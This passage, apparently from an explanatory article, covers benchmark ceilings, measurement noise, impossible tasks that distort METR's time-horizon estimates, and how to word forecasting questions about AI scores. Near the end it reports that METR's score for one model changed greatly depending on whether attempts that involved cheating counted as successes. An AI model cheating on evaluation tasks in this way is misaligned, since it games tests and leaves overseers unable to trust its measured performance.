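The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. This comparison doesn't test whether a benchmark's ceiling is below 100 per cent, because both versions allow scores up to 100. They acknowledge that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models do well, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

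Adding a noise term to the formula makes it possible to treat a benchmark as a sensor, an instrument that measures capability with a precision that depends on where the reading falls. Let s be the typical gap between actual scores and the curve. A score P then determines capability to within about

s / (α × P × (1 − P))

With s at 2 percentage points and a slope of 2, capability can be estimated to within 0.04 units from a score of 50 per cent, or about a month of progress. At 95 per cent the uncertainty is 0.21 units, or four to five months, because the curve is nearly flat there and a small random change in the score corresponds to a large difference in capability. If the true ceiling is U and the chance level is zero, the expression becomes s × U / (α × P × (U − P)). With a ceiling of 90 per cent, the capability estimate from a score of 87 per cent is uncertain by 0.34 units, but wrongly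 assuming a ceiling of 100 per cent would give an uncertainty of only 0.09.

These figures are based on equal noise at every score, but scores usually vary less near the ends of the scale. If the only noise comes from which items happen to be chosen, the uncertainty at a score of 95 per cent is 2.3 times that at 50 per cent, rather than 5.3 times. Benchmark designers also have to trade precision for range. A test whose items are all about equally hard has a steep slope and is precise over a narrow band of capability, while one whose items vary widely in difficulty covers a wider band less precisely.

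### Impossible tasks and METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon converts success rates into a task length, and impossible tasks distort it too. The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation, which uses about 230 tasks. METR fits the following curve to each model's results:

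P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope. The task length at which the model succeeds with probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 10 × 1/4, or 2.5 hours.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because their tests are broken. To succeed on 80 per cent of all tasks, the model must succeed on 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent, of the sound ones. To succeed on half of all tasks, it needs 56 per cent of the sound ones. If the curve above describes the model's results on sound tasks, it reaches 89 per cent at 1.25 hours and 56 per cent at 8 hours. The impossible tasks have halved its 80 per cent horizon but shortened its 50 per cent horizon by only a fifth. At success rates of 90 per cent and above, it has no horizon. METR's *Time horizon limitations*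 (2026) warns that if broken tasks stopped scores at 98 per cent, METR would estimate every model's 99 per cent horizon as zero.

Those are the lengths at which the model's real success rate passes 80 and 50 per cent. METR's estimates can differ from them because its fitted curve rises to 100 per cent for very short tasks, which assumes that none of them are impossible. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that fail. The penalty for a failure is 6.9 units if the curve gave the model a 99.9 per cent chance of success and 2.3 units if it gave 90 per cent. A few failures on short tasks therefore flatten the curve, which lowers the estimated 80 per cent horizon. For the strongest models, this also raises the estimated 50 per cent horizon, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at those lengths.

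METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons after counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Impossible short tasks could therefore make a leading model's 50 per cent horizon look longer than it is.

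The closest METR's note comes to modelling impossible tasks is an alternative curve that multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional slips on easy tasks. METR based the figure on research on human reliability but did not consider it carefully. A suite in which one task in ten was impossible would need a much larger correction, a factor of 0.9. A single factor would also treat slips and impossible tasks alike. A model that slips will usually succeed on another attempt, but it will fail an impossible task on all eight of METR's usual attempts. Another of METR's alternatives allows for this by letting repeated attempts at a task share a common success rate.

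Any impossible tasks are also more likely to be among the longer ones, where failures look like the limit of a model's ability. METR measured the length of many tasks by timing people who completed them, so those tasks are presumably possible. Researchers estimated the length of the others because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded, and METR notes that most of the longer tasks have no human times. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, shows how much a few long tasks can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours.

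When METR fitted alternative curves, its estimates of recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 35 per cent, and its estimates of their 80 per cent horizons rose by up to 100 per cent. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Wording a forecasting question

Many of these difficulties lead to disputes about the result unless the question writer settles them in advance. The first thing to settle is which items count. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a play-money market on the AI Digest question, one person complained that OpenAI had reported its score on only 477 of the 500 tasks. A system that passed 382 of the 477 would score 80.1 per cent. On the full set it could score anything from 76.4 to 81.0 per cent, depending on the 23 missing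 tasks. The selection can matter much more for time horizons. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7.

A forecasting question should also specify the benchmark's version by date. The survey's Cybench question covered the 40 tasks in the original paper, whatever the benchmark's maintainers changed later. Specifying a version of OSWorld was harder, because its maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose problems change regularly. The median expert had predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 on its hard problems. GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent on the problems from one quarter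 of 2025. Because the question counts the best score on any version, the answer can't be lower than 33 per cent even if every later set is harder, and it depends partly on which version was easiest.

Question writers also have to specify what happens when someone corrects a benchmark item. They can keep the old answer key, regrade the old answers or switch to the new version. Keeping the old key makes the result comparable with the scores that forecasters saw, but evaluators may stop publishing scores for a version they know is faulty, so the question needs a fallback. Switching can change the outcome by far more than a year of progress would, as the correction of FrontierMath did. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will use a new set of tasks if METR releases a clear successor of comparable difficulty. This is sensible, but someone has to judge whether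 the difficulty is comparable, and the question names a person to make the final decision.

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the items do. A system with a 50 per cent chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 97 per cent of the time. Both Manifold questions exclude results in which the test itself picks the best of several attempts, because human programmers don't have that advantage. They also cap the cost of computing at what it would cost to hire people for the same work.

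Finally, the question should name the evaluator and the test software, which gives the model its tools, runs its answers and grades them. OpenAI reported about 25 per cent for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's own runs was 18.7 per cent. The survey showed forecasters OpenAI's figure but used Epoch AI's evaluation for the result. The question should also state the grading rules. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). If the question specified only "the METR time horizon", whoever decided the answer would have to choose how to count those attempts.

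A question that settles these points might ask for the highest score that a named evaluator will have published by 31 December 2027 for any model on version 2 of a benchmark, using all 500 items, one attempt per item and version 1.3 of the test software. Later corrections would not count, and if the evaluator stopped testing version 2, the last published score would decide the answer.

### Forecasting the score or the ability

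Even when a question about a future score is well worded, a forecaster can have reason to predict a lower score but faster growth in ability. In the first example, the score rose from 60 to 80 per cent. With a ceiling of 100, the ratio of successes to failures on the sound items grew by a factor of 2.7. With a ceiling of 90, it grew by a factor of 4. A forecaster who believes in the lower ceiling should therefore predict a lower score for next year but faster growth in ability. Near the ceiling, the score becomes easy to predict and provides little information about ability.

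A forecast can be right about a score and still leave the models' ability in doubt. On FrontierMath, the median forecast of 40 per cent was almost exactly right, whereas Epoch AI's reviewer had expected more than 50 per cent and thought 75 not unreasonable, because models seemed able to solve most of the graduate-level problems. The reviewer attributed the error to misjudging the problems' difficulty and reading too much into o3's early result. The later correction of the benchmark suggests another reason. Only about 57 per cent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had no known errors, so if models earned points only on those, a score of 40.7 per cent meant solving about 71 per cent of them. The true share was probably lower, because some faulty problems still had usable answers, but the reviewer's view of the models' ability may have been more accurate than the score.

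A forecasting question about a measurement can resolve without any new measurements. A commenter on the Manifold question about doubling times pointed out that if METR published no further results, the question would resolve to 3.7 months, based on the models released in the year up to Claude Opus 4.6. That answer would be correct under the rules but would contain no information about later models.

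Ability on a benchmark is also different from usefulness. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Forecasters can predict ability and score separately. They first estimate how often the best system will succeed on sound items, say 95 per cent, and then multiply that rate by each plausible ceiling. With a chance level near zero, ceilings of 85, 90 and 95 per cent give scores of about 81, 86 and 90 per cent. If an audit later establishes the ceiling, they can use that figure without changing their estimate of ability.
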